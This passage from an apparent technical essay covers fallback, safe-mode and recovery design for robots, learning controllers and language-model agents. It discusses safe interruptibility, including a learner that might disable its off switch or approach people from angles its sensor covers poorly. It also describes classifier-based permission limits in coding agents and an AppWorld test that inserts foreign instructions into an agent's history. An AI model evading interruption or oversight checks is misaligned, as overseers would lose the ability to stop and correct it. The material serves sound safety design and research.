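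- In the open state, the breaker rejects every request at once, which spares the caller a long wait and gives the service time to recover.
- After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

The half-open state is a small-scale recovery mode. Unlike in shadow running, the system carries out real requests, but so few that a failure does little harm.

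Engineers often make the breaker wait longer after each failed trial. If a service is down for an hour, a breaker that tries every 10 seconds makes 360 trials. If the wait starts at 10 seconds and doubles after each failure, the breaker makes only eight trials during the outage, but the ninth comes 25 minutes after the service recovers. With the wait capped at five minutes, the breaker makes 15 trials during the outage and tries again within five minutes of the recovery. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps thousands of breakers from sending their trials at the same moment.

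A successful trial shows that the service can answer a few requests, but not that it can handle the full load. If every breaker closes after its first success, the returning traffic can overload the service again. It is safer to restore traffic gradually, just as the robot's speed limit rises in stages.

### When overload outlasts its cause

Removing the original cause of a failure is sometimes not enough for recovery. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures in which a brief trigger starts an overload and a feedback loop keeps it going after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations and attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to this mechanism.

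For example, suppose a service can process 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. It works through them in order, and users' programs give up after one second without an answer and retry up to twice. The service then stalls for ten seconds:

1. At least 8,000 requests pile up, which is eight seconds of work.
2. When the service resumes, it starts with the oldest requests. Their senders have already given up, so the work is wasted.
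3. New requests join the back of the queue and also wait longer than a second, so their senders retry twice.
4. Each request now arrives three times, which makes 2,400 per second. The service can process only 1,000, so the queue keeps growing.

The stall is over and the normal load is well within capacity, but the service still produces almost no useful answers. Reducing new requests from 800 to 500 per second would not help, because three attempts at each request still make 1,500 attempts per second. The queue shrinks only when new requests fall below 333 per second, a third of capacity, so the system has an unintended hysteresis that hinders recovery.

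The retries do this damage only because the service uses its capacity on requests that nobody is waiting for. If it could discard those with almost no work, it would have to complete only 800 useful requests per second and would catch up. Another remedy is to limit retries to, say, 10% of normal traffic. The total load would then be at most 880 requests per second, and the queue would shrink without any reduction in new requests.

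An engineer who looks only for the trigger would find a ten-second stall that ended long ago, so the release conditions for an overloaded system should include queue length and the number of retries. The stalled robotaxis that blocked one another in San Francisco may have created a similar loop.

### Switching back automatically

In most of the Simplex designs that Luo and colleagues reviewed, the safe controller stays in control once it takes over, even if the danger soon passes. This avoids a premature return to normal operation, but the system may then fail to do its job, and the safe controller may not be safe in every situation.

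Their alternative, Dynamic Simplex, uses different methods for the two directions. To switch to the safe controller, it looks only one step ahead, which is fast. To switch back, it simulates 500 possible futures with different weather, traffic and sensor faults over the next three sections of road. It scores each step of a return as

$$R = \text{speed} - \text{collision risk} - 0.5\,c$$

where $c$ is zero for the first switch and then grows with the number of switches. The penalty applies only to switching back, so it never delays a switch to safety. The car may also return to the learned controller only on main roads, overpasses and motorways, and not at intersections, on roundabouts or while changing lanes.

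Luo and colleagues compared three rules in a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. All sensors worked in one set of tests, while in another the centre camera became permanently blocked at a random moment.

| Rule for switching back | Unfinished runs, sensors working | Unfinished runs, camera blocked | Median time on the slowest track, sensors working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 of 120 | 31 of 120 | 565 s |
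| Looking one step ahead | 3 of 120 | 33 of 120 | 427 s |
| Planning ahead | 1 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 362 s |

The short-sighted rule did well until the camera failed. It then often returned control to a learned controller whose camera input was no longer reliable. Planning ahead prevented most of the resulting failures. Never switching back did badly because the safe controller could not finish one of the tracks in any run. That track accounts for 30 of the 31 unfinished runs in each set.

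These results support a planned return but don't prove that it is safe. The planner learned from simulated driving how weather, traffic and faults behave, and a neural network estimated the collision risk. If the simulations left out a kind of fault, a return could look much safer than it is.

A designer can reduce this risk by adding a physical condition for returning control. The warehouse robot's fallback has to take over when a shelf is 1.31 metres away. If the learned controller gets control back only when at least 5.3 metres of aisle are free, the robot can drive at 2 metres per second for two seconds before the fallback has to take over again. This rule prevents an immediate switch back to the fallback, but it doesn't test whether the original fault has gone.

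### Should a person have to release the system?

The best argument for human release is that a monitor can detect only problems that show up in its metrics. If those metrics missed a fault before, the recovery tests may miss it too. A person can look at the wheel, notice that the floor is wet or remember that another robot failed in the same aisle. Human release matters more when a mistake would be permanent, as when a software agent deletes data.

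However, a human needs time to release a system from safe mode, and must be in contact with it. Nobody could have released Proba-3's Coronagraph during the month it was out of contact. Waiting can also be dangerous if the safe state is a stop in a traffic lane, or if the safe controller performs poorly in the conditions, as it did on one of the test tracks.

Staff also have to keep up with the releases. If people step too close to each of 50 warehouse robots twice a day and every release takes ten minutes, staff would spend almost 17 hours a day on releases. Nearly all of those robots would be healthy, so staff might start approving releases without checking the robots.

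Who releases the robot can reasonably depend on why it entered safe mode. If a person stepped too close, the robot can release itself once the area has been clear for 30 seconds and the distance sensor has passed a self-test. If the cause was a high error rate, an engineer should record a cause and a repair before the robot is released. The latch still applies in both cases.

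## What changes when the controller being switched is still learning?

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores the result of each action. The training program gradually adjusts the controller's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the controller collects more reward over time.

Many controllers finish learning before deployment, but some keep learning while they operate. Switching to safe mode also changes the data these controllers learn from. The recoverable region depends only on the fallback controller and the machine, so it stays valid as the learning controller changes. The monitor's baseline may become invalid, because it describes an earlier version of the learning controller.

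### How interruptions change what a robot learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the average reward for going outside is only 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

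Safe mode's effect on a robot that is still learning depends on how the robot learns. Suppose the robot chooses between two routes. Route B gives a reward of 7. Route A leads to a doorway, where the robot can continue and get a reward of 10 or stop and get nothing. Safe mode forces it to stop there half the time.

Sarsa and Q-learning, two standard learning methods, both keep an estimate $Q$ of the total reward that follows each action. At the doorway, both learn that carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. They differ in how they pass this information back to the choice of route:

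$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(A) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(A) + \alpha\,Q(\text{doorway, action taken})$$

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(A) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(A) + \alpha\,\max_a Q(\text{doorway}, a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, which is "stop" half the time, so its estimate for route A settles around 5 and the robot picks route B. Q-learning uses the best action available at the doorway, so its estimate for route A stays at 10.

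Q-learning gives this result only if the software records the forced stop as the robot's own action. If the software instead recorded "carry on" with a reward of 0, as if a locked door had blocked the way, Q-learning would also value route A at 5. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than as part of its surroundings.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa lacks it. A small change repairs Sarsa by making its update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. They could not say whether designers can easily repair policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

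The proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't always take effect. In one version, the probability that an interruption at step $t$ takes effect is $1 - 1/\ln t$. After a million steps, about 7% of interruptions would still fail. That failure rate might be acceptable for a signal that keeps the robot out of a dusty aisle, but not for an emergency stop in front of a person.

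### False alarms and real hazards

Whether the robot should go on valuing route A at 10 depends on why safe mode stopped it. If a faulty sensor at the doorway caused the stops, Q-learning's estimate of 10 is right, because the robot can earn 10 on every trip once someone replaces the sensor. A robot trained with Sarsa would keep taking route B, and lose 3 per trip, until it had retried route A often enough to correct its estimate.

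If the stops prevented collisions with forklifts, a value of 10 for carrying on is dangerously wrong. The robot has carried on only when the doorway was clear, so it has no data on the other trips. If each of those would have ended in a collision with a reward of −100, carrying on without safe mode would be worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100$, or −45 on average. In the proofs, some interruptions are allowed to fail, so the robot gets the missing data from actual collisions.

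Sarsa avoids the dangerous route in this case because of how often the robot stops, regardless of how bad the accident would have been. If safe mode stopped only 20% of trips, Sarsa would value route A at 8 and choose it, even if every stop prevented a collision.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the data doesn't solve the problem either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can also bias the learner, and here it would leave only the trips with a clear doorway.

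A better solution is probably to use the cause an engineer records before releasing the robot from safe mode. After a false alarm, the software can treat the stop as a forced action and leave the value of route A unchanged. After a real hazard, it can attach a penalty to the action the robot had selected. With a penalty of 20 for each prevented collision, continuing would be worth −5 on average. Stopping at the doorway would then be the best action on route A, so even Q-learning would value the route at 0 and choose route B.

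A penalty also gives the robot a reason to avoid the stop itself. Orseau and Armstrong worry about a learner that disables its off switch. A warehouse robot is unlikely to do that, but it might learn to approach people from an angle that its distance sensor covers poorly. The learner should therefore have no control over the monitor's sensors, limits or records.

If the robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, it should expect the shutdown and put its box down first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

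### Shielding and Recovery RL

A safety layer can prevent accidents during learning by checking each action before the robot carries it out. But the controller may then never learn to be safe by itself.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a layer, which they call a shield, before learning starts. They begin with a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, and treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still follow the rule afterwards, whichever of those moves the environment makes.

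One example is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close. As with a recoverable region, the shield has to intervene well before the tank reaches its limit.

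A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the learner's choice afterwards. In the second design, the designer must decide how to score the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options:

- The learner receives a penalty for the rejected action. This discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains none.
- The learner credits the rejected action with the reward from the safe action that replaced it. The learner then has no reason to avoid unsafe choices.

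With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

Building a shield requires a usable model. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead learns the safety layer from examples of accidents. One policy pursues the task, and a second, the recovery policy, is trained only to reduce risk and takes over when the estimated probability of an accident exceeds a threshold. In six simulated tasks, this method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about three times as many on a real robot arm, though with only three runs per method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in charge when violations occurred, so the handover often failed to prevent an accident.

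### Which action should the learner record?

When a safety layer replaces an action, the training data can contain either the action the controller proposed or the one the robot carried out. Recovery RL keeps both. The recovery policy and the risk estimate learn from the executed actions, because both depend on what those actions lead to. The task policy learns from its own proposals, paired with what happened after the replacement. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left the proposed actions out of the task policy's training data, the robot rarely completed its task, probably because the policy received no feedback on its unsafe proposals and kept making them.

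Recording proposals this way makes the learner treat the interruption as part of its environment, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to avoid. In the two-route example, Q-learning would value route A at 5. Recording proposals suits a layer that intervenes for real hazards, but the robot would also learn to avoid places where the layer raises false alarms.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimates on executed actions, since otherwise outcomes get attributed to actions that were never taken. This is sound for predicting an action's effects, but training the policy only on replacement actions can fail badly.

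In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) used two learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a pendulum, then tested each controller from 1,000 starting positions. Controllers that learned from the fallback's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps, while controllers penalized for their own unrecoverable proposals proposed none. Replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions instead of the fallback's did not change the number of failed runs.

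### Does a controller come to depend on its safety layer?

The most direct test is to switch the layer off after training. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, did this with 880 controllers. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, all in simulation. The researchers compared five ways of training:

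1. without a safety layer
2. without a layer, but with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
3. with a layer and no penalty
4. with a layer and a penalty each time it intervened
5. with a layer, recording its corrected actions as the controller's own

They trained ten controllers for each combination of task, method, layer and learning algorithm, each starting from different random numbers. Each controller then attempted its task 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off. The table gives the success rates for controllers trained with PPO and one kind of layer, which simulates the fallback controller to check whether it could still recover. Like Sarsa, PPO learns from the actions of its current policy.

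| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the layer on | Success with the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on their layer, and that a penalty makes this less likely. Controllers trained in the same way also differed, so chance plays a part. A team that finds one controller independent of its layer therefore has to repeat the test each time it retrains the controller.

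A controller can also depend on the safety layer to stay within limits even if it completes its task about as often without it. A different layer, which checks a safe region defined in advance, was tested on docking in two dimensions. Controllers trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the layer and 83% without it, but without it they broke a safety limit on about 155 of 230 steps in an average run. Controllers trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs without the layer and broke a limit on about one step per run. The test should therefore count broken limits as well as completed tasks.

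Recording corrected actions worked very badly with PPO. In the same docking task, none of these controllers succeeded, and the layer had to intervene at almost every step. The method worked well on the pendulum, though, with another algorithm, SAC, which can also learn from the actions of older policies. SAC's controllers almost never docked with any method, possibly because the designers of the task had tuned the rewards for PPO, so their docking results are little help in judging the layers.

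Hamilton and colleagues rated the second method, a penalty without a layer, as the most effective overall. That method works in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on a real machine, they recommend a layer with a penalty for interventions.

### What the 2025 and 2026 experiments add

Recent work often examines how well a controller can perform when the safety layer stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can train inside a safety filter, without any information about the filter, and still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits. The result holds if the filter blocks every violation, restricts the controller as little as possible, and remains in place after training.

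A real filter may not meet those conditions. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the proof for the ideal filter doesn't guarantee that the finished controller is safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also relies on a learned filter and says it is critical to use the same one in training and operation. Its robots learn to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

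*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) provides some evidence that a controller doesn't grow more dependent on its safety filter as it learns. While one was learning to steer a drifting car, the filter corrected it heavily at first but much less later. However, the comparison includes only three training episodes, and the drop in corrections doesn't show how the car would drive without the filter.

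In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the safety layer and its penalty doubled a measure of how far the controller let a pole-balancing cart stray from its target, and tripled it for a quadrotor drone. The researchers removed both together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

A learning controller can come to depend on the safety layer that helps it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield in a small grid world where an opponent tries to catch the learner. Because the shield is designed for the worst possible opponent, the learner can focus on its task instead of learning to escape. It may then be unable to escape if someone later removes the shield.

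*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a training method meant to make the controller itself safer. The method alternates steps that improve performance with blocks of steps that improve safety, so the designer doesn't have to choose a single weight to balance the two goals. This may reduce how often a safety layer has to intervene.

Even if the layer always stays on, depending on it is risky, because the layer can fail and a dependent controller uses it far more often. Suppose the warehouse robot's fallback controller fails once in 10,000 takeovers. If the learned controller triggers one takeover a day, a failure occurs on average about every 27 years. If it routinely drives at shelves and relies on the fallback to brake 200 times a day, a failure occurs on average every 50 days.

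### Telling progress from drift

When a learning controller improves, its old alarm limit can become too high to detect faults reliably. Suppose the warehouse robot's normal error rate falls from 5% to 3% over several months, and a fault then doubles it to 6%. Under the old limit of 11 errors, only 4% of windows trigger an alarm. Lowering the limit to 8 would raise that to 25%, while keeping the rate of false alarms about the same as it was before the robot improved.

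The monitor could lower the limit automatically, as a rolling baseline does, but errors may have fallen only because the robot has learned to drive more slowly. The monitor should therefore also check how many boxes the robot delivers per hour. A rise in errors doesn't always mean drift, because a learner that has found a shorter route with tighter corners may make more small errors and still do its job better.

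One way to find the cause of a change is to save a copy of the controller with learning turned off. The copy and the learning controller steer in alternate windows, under the same limits and on the same routes, and the monitor compares each controller's results with that controller's earlier results.

| Saved version | Current version | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fewer errors | Progress | Keep the update and record a new baseline |
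| No change | More errors | A bad update | Return to the saved version |
| More errors | More errors | The robot or the warehouse has changed | Stop updating and look for the cause |
| More errors | No change | The learner has adapted to a change | Check for a hidden fault |

If a wheel wears slowly, the learner may compensate and keep the error rate at 5% until the wheel fails. A monitor that watches only the learner's current version would miss the wear.

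The comparison takes time. If both versions have an error rate of 5%, the measured difference between them after 20 windows each has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance, so the test detects large changes better than small ones.

### Freezing, rollback and retraining

The simplest option is to stop all learning when the robot enters drift mode. The monitor then measures the same controller in every window, but the controller can't adapt to a fault or to the lower speed. In a stricter design by Phan and colleagues, the learned controller never changes while it is in charge.

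Freezing a controller's learning risks leaving its behaviour outdated. If the warehouse gets a new floor on which the frozen controller makes more errors, waiting will not reduce them. Freezing gives an engineer time to find the cause, but it doesn't adapt the controller to a lasting change.

If an update caused the problem, the robot can roll back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the controller. This is quick, but it discards everything the controller has learned since that checkpoint.

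The latest checkpoint may also contain the bad update. If an update raises the error rate to 8%, the two consecutive high windows that trigger an alarm take more than an hour to appear in about one case in five. A robot that saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps only the latest could therefore overwrite its last good version before the alarm. It should keep several checkpoints and return to one that has passed the recovery tests.

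Each checkpoint also needs its own baseline and training data. If the software restores the controller but keeps the data that caused a mistake, the controller may learn the same mistake again.

A lasting change requires retraining. Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller while the fallback controller is driving. The learned controller keeps proposing actions that are not carried out, and a simulation calculates where each one would have taken the robot one step later. Proposals that would have led to an unrecoverable state receive a large penalty. This produces data on dangerous actions without carrying them out, but the data are only as accurate as the simulation.

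Phan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the learned controller about 71,000 updates. They then tested four versions of the learned controller without the fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Result of the run | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
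|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

The final version was better in every respect, and three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. But after 20,000 updates, the rover ran out of time more often than before, and its average reward was lower. An engineer who looked only at unrecoverable actions would have missed this decline. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so these results don't show how well the retrained rover would cope with a different layout.

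Phan and colleagues simulated an insulin pump that started with a deliberately undertrained controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. A well-trained controller would have less room to improve.

The main risk of retraining after a switch is biased data, because the robot encounters only the situations that the fallback controller allows. Suppose the warehouse robot learns from its last 10,000 decisions, and the fallback drives at 0.5 metres per second. After 100 minutes, every decision in the data comes from slow driving. The learning controller could then lose the ability to take corners at 2 metres per second, which it will need when the robot returns to stable mode.

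Keeping older data reduces this risk. Phan and colleagues found that retraining was more stable when it started with the original training data. Collecting data while the learned controller was driving also helped, as did adding random variation to the recorded proposals. *FAITH* keeps earlier examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations so that its safety filter doesn't forget them as the controller improves and such situations become rarer.

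The monitor should treat a retrained controller as a new one. The warehouse robot should test it in the stages of recovery mode, then gather a new baseline in learning mode. The ceiling should stay the same so that repeated retraining can't gradually raise the error rate that counts as normal.

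## How do AI agents built on language models use fallback and recovery?

A language model is a neural network that generates text. An AI agent built on a language model runs it in a loop. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. A surrounding program carries it out with a software tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. A task can take hundreds of steps. For example, the warehouse might use an agent to reorder stock by reading sales records, comparing prices, emailing suppliers and updating the stock database.

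An agent built on a language model is harder to monitor than a robot because it has no equations of motion to predict the effects of its actions. An engineer can calculate the robot's braking distance, but not how a supplier will respond to the agent's email. There is also no agreed way to measure the agent's error. The robot's monitor compares predicted and measured positions every 0.6 seconds, but two people may disagree about whether an agent's web search was a mistake.

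Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for agents than for robots. A robot that stops in an aisle is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through a price update leaves some products with old prices and others with new ones. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

### Detecting drift without an error rate

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) adapts an idea from the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a machine's position from noisy measurements. The filter predicts each measurement before it arrives. The gap between prediction and measurement, called the innovation, shows whether the estimate is still good.

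The test agent searches for passages that help answer a question. Its state is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of what it expects to find, and an embedding model converts each retrieved passage into a list of the same kind. The innovation is

$$\nu = 1 - \cos(\text{state}, \text{passage})$$

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their meanings diverge. The monitor squares this value, divides it by a typical value from normal runs, and averages the last three results into a drift score. Each experiment has three phases:

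1. In the nominal phase, the agent works normally. The monitor gathers a baseline and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile.
2. In the perturbation phase, from step 5 of 30, the search tool receives a query that belongs to a different question. The passages are genuine but irrelevant.
3. In the recovery phase, once the score exceeds the threshold, a controller can switch to a fallback tool, give new passages less weight, or partly restore an earlier state. Recovery is complete when the score falls to 85% of the threshold.

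The monitor detected drift in 79% of 120 runs, on average 7.8 steps after the change. The agent recovered in only 3% of those runs (about three), taking four steps on average. With so few recoveries, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

Without the fallback tool, the agent received only irrelevant passages and never recovered. Removing other parts of the controller made recovery more frequent, raising the rate to 11% when the controller no longer restored earlier states and to 19% when it no longer reduced the weight of new passages. This is probably because "recovery" only means a low drift score. An agent that gives irrelevant passages full weight soon predicts more of them, so its score falls even though it has moved away from the question. A rolling baseline can hide a worn wheel in the same way. Measuring the distance from the original question reveals the problem,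 but Or uses that measure only to evaluate the runs, not to control the agent.

Without the controller, the score crossed the threshold in only 7% of runs, which the paper takes as a sign that instability stays hidden without monitoring. But in the published algorithm, the controller changes nothing until the first detection, so the detection rates with and without it should be similar. The experiment also used only one dataset and an agent that was never optimised to answer the questions, so it provides little evidence about agents in commercial use.

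### Rolling back an agent and its actions

To undo the effects of drift, a system must first establish when the drift began. A task can usually be done correctly in more than one way, so a single correct sequence of steps is a poor reference for finding that point. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the onset of drift as the first step after which the agent's actions no longer match any valid way of completing the task.

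They call a change irreversible if the agent has no operation that restores the previous state using only the information it has at the time of recovery. If the stock agent overwrites a price without recording the old one, the change is irreversible under this definition, even though changing a price is easy. The right recovery depends on what the agent did after the onset:

| Kind of drift | What happened | Recovery |
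|---|---|---|
| Transient read drift | The agent only read data, after a one-off mistake | Restore the message history from before the onset |
| Persistent read drift | The agent only read data, but the cause remains, such as a misleading document | Restore the history and add a warning about the cause |
| Write drift | The agent changed something outside itself | Repair every change and restore the history, or call a person |

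Restoring the history resets the agent but not the database it has altered or the emails it has sent.

El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small language model to manage the recovery. It starts at the step where the problem is suspected to have begun and works backwards, deciding whether each step fits the task. If a step doesn't fit, the model lists any changes the agent made, looks up the documentation of the affected programs and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible. It stops after several steps in a row that do fit, then chooses whether to roll back or hand the case to a person. The current version hands the case to a person if it finds any change.

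The researchers tested the two kinds of read drift on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. They did this by inserting an instruction for a different task into the agent's history. The agents used OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how much of the tasks they completed. In the last column, the agent's own model managed the recovery instead of the small model.

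| Agent and drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Small recovery model | Agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transient | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, persistent | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, persistent | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Recovery clearly helped, but the smaller differences may be due to chance, because GPT-4o's score without drift varied by seven percentage points between the two sets of runs. The weaker agent benefited less from recovery from persistent drift because it often failed to use the warning after the rollback.

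The method received the suspected onset from an outside source, so the experiment doesn't test detection. An estimate earlier than the real onset would be a particular problem, because the backward search would find only steps that fit the task and never examine the later ones. The method also assumes that every step after the onset is off task. If an agent drifts, returns to its task for a few steps and drifts again, the search may stop at those on-task steps and leave the original cause in the history.

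There is no end-to-end test for write drift, the most dangerous kind of drift. A larger language model graded how well the small model sorted changes into reversible and irreversible. Training raised that grade only from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that the grading model may not correctly identify which operations can actually undo a change.

### Predicting a breach and escalating the response

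Another approach is to restrict an agent before it breaks a limit. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, base theirs on viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within a set of acceptable states. A recoverable region rests on a similar idea. Their framework allows an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \geq \hat{B}(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the agent's estimated ability to act correctly, $\hat{B}$ is an estimated upper bound on hidden risk, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The hidden risk includes drift in behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination.

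The framework also combines the distances from three limits into an index between −1 and 1. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values to predict when the index will reach zero. If the index is 0.4 and falls by 0.01 per action, it will reach zero after 40 more actions. When too few actions remain, a controller tightens the limits, and as a last resort it stops the agent. The controller can never loosen a limit by itself, so an attacker cannot trick it into doing so. But a false alarm may leave a restriction in place until someone resets it.

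A line fitted to 50 values is also slow to reflect a sudden decline. Suppose the index has been steady at 0.5 and starts to fall by 0.02 per action. Ten actions later, it is at 0.3 and at that rate will reach zero in 15 more, but the estimate from the line is 132. The framework includes a check for curved trends but runs it only on request.

Averaging can also hide an exceeded limit. If the drift measure, which has a weight of 0.5, is 20% over its limit and the other two distances are both 0.8, the index is still 0.3. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this and also classify each limit separately. They call the resulting late prediction conservative, although a late warning is more dangerous than an early one. They leave quantitative testing to later work, so the framework's false-alarm and detection rates are unknown.

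The mobile-network system by Ghassemi and colleagues responds to drift in steps. It first recalibrates, then tries fine-tuning (further training on recent data), and if neither helps, it replaces the program or falls back on its rule-based policy. The researchers ran it only as an emulation on one workstation, with artificially introduced drift, and the response got as far as replacing the program. The emulation shows that the steps can follow one another, but the detector's settings are still undecided, so it doesn't show that the monitor would start them at the right time.

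The way this system divides work may be more useful to other designers. A language model sets goals, and small local programs control the radio equipment. In the emulation, the language model took up to 0.85 seconds in 95% of cases to break a goal into tasks and choose programs for them, while one radio-control step took about 0.2 milliseconds. If the language model fails, the network keeps running but becomes less efficient.

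### Amazon's guidance for agents

None of these four papers reports results from a deployed agent. Two present simulations, one presents an emulation, and one is theoretical. In practice, developers use simpler rules based on failure counts.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a circuit breaker for every outside service an agent depends on. In its example, the breaker trips at a 50% error rate within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, then tries the service again every 30 seconds. Every agent can read the breaker's stored state, so they don't each have to discover the same failure.

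A percentage limit also needs a minimum number of calls before the breaker can open. Suppose the limit is 50% of calls in a minute, an agent calls a service twice a minute, and 5% of calls normally fail. One failure is enough to reach the limit, so the breaker would open about once every ten minutes with nothing wrong. If many agents together make 100 calls a minute, it would take 50 chance failures to reach the limit, which is practically impossible.

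AWS also recommends a sequence of fallbacks for each function. If a tool fails, the agent tries an equivalent one, then continues with reduced functions, and finally hands the task to a person. If a language model is unavailable, another model takes over. If several agents can't coordinate, a single agent does what it can. Users should be told when quality drops so that they don't unknowingly rely on a worse answer.

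These measures deal with services that fail to respond. They don't detect an agent that orders the wrong goods, because every call to the ordering service succeeds.

AWS recommends testing recovery every quarter by deliberately causing failures outside the live system. This also seems to conflict with Gabrielson's advice, published by the same company, to use essential fallbacks in the live system as often as possible. A backup model that receives real requests only during outages could go unused for months while the tasks and tools around it change.

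### Handing control back to the user

Coding agents, which write and run software, have operating modes much like a robot's. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the modes of the company's agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer alternative or asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

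OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar rule. According to its documentation, the automatic reviewer interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. After a single denial, the agent may continue only with a much safer alternative, and must otherwise stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, so stopping at the first one would often be unnecessary.

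The second limit in each rule catches blocks that aren't consecutive. If a reviewer blocks every other action, starting with the first, Codex stops at the 19th review and Claude Code returns to manual approval at the 39th. The rules differ more in long sessions. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, Claude Code reaches 20 blocks after about 1,000 actions on average, even if the session is going well. At that rate, Codex would almost never reach ten denials in 50 reviews.

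Claude Code also becomes more cautious when a signal is missing. If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, the agent may not carry it out. A session that can't use auto mode starts in Manual mode. Once the server turns auto mode off, a simple latch keeps it off until the session ends. Automated runs without a chosen mode now also start in Manual mode and deny any action that needs approval, unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. Unlike Waymo's cars, which waited for their remote staff, the agent doesn't wait indefinitely for an absent user.

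Returning control to the user helps only if the user notices dangerous actions. Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

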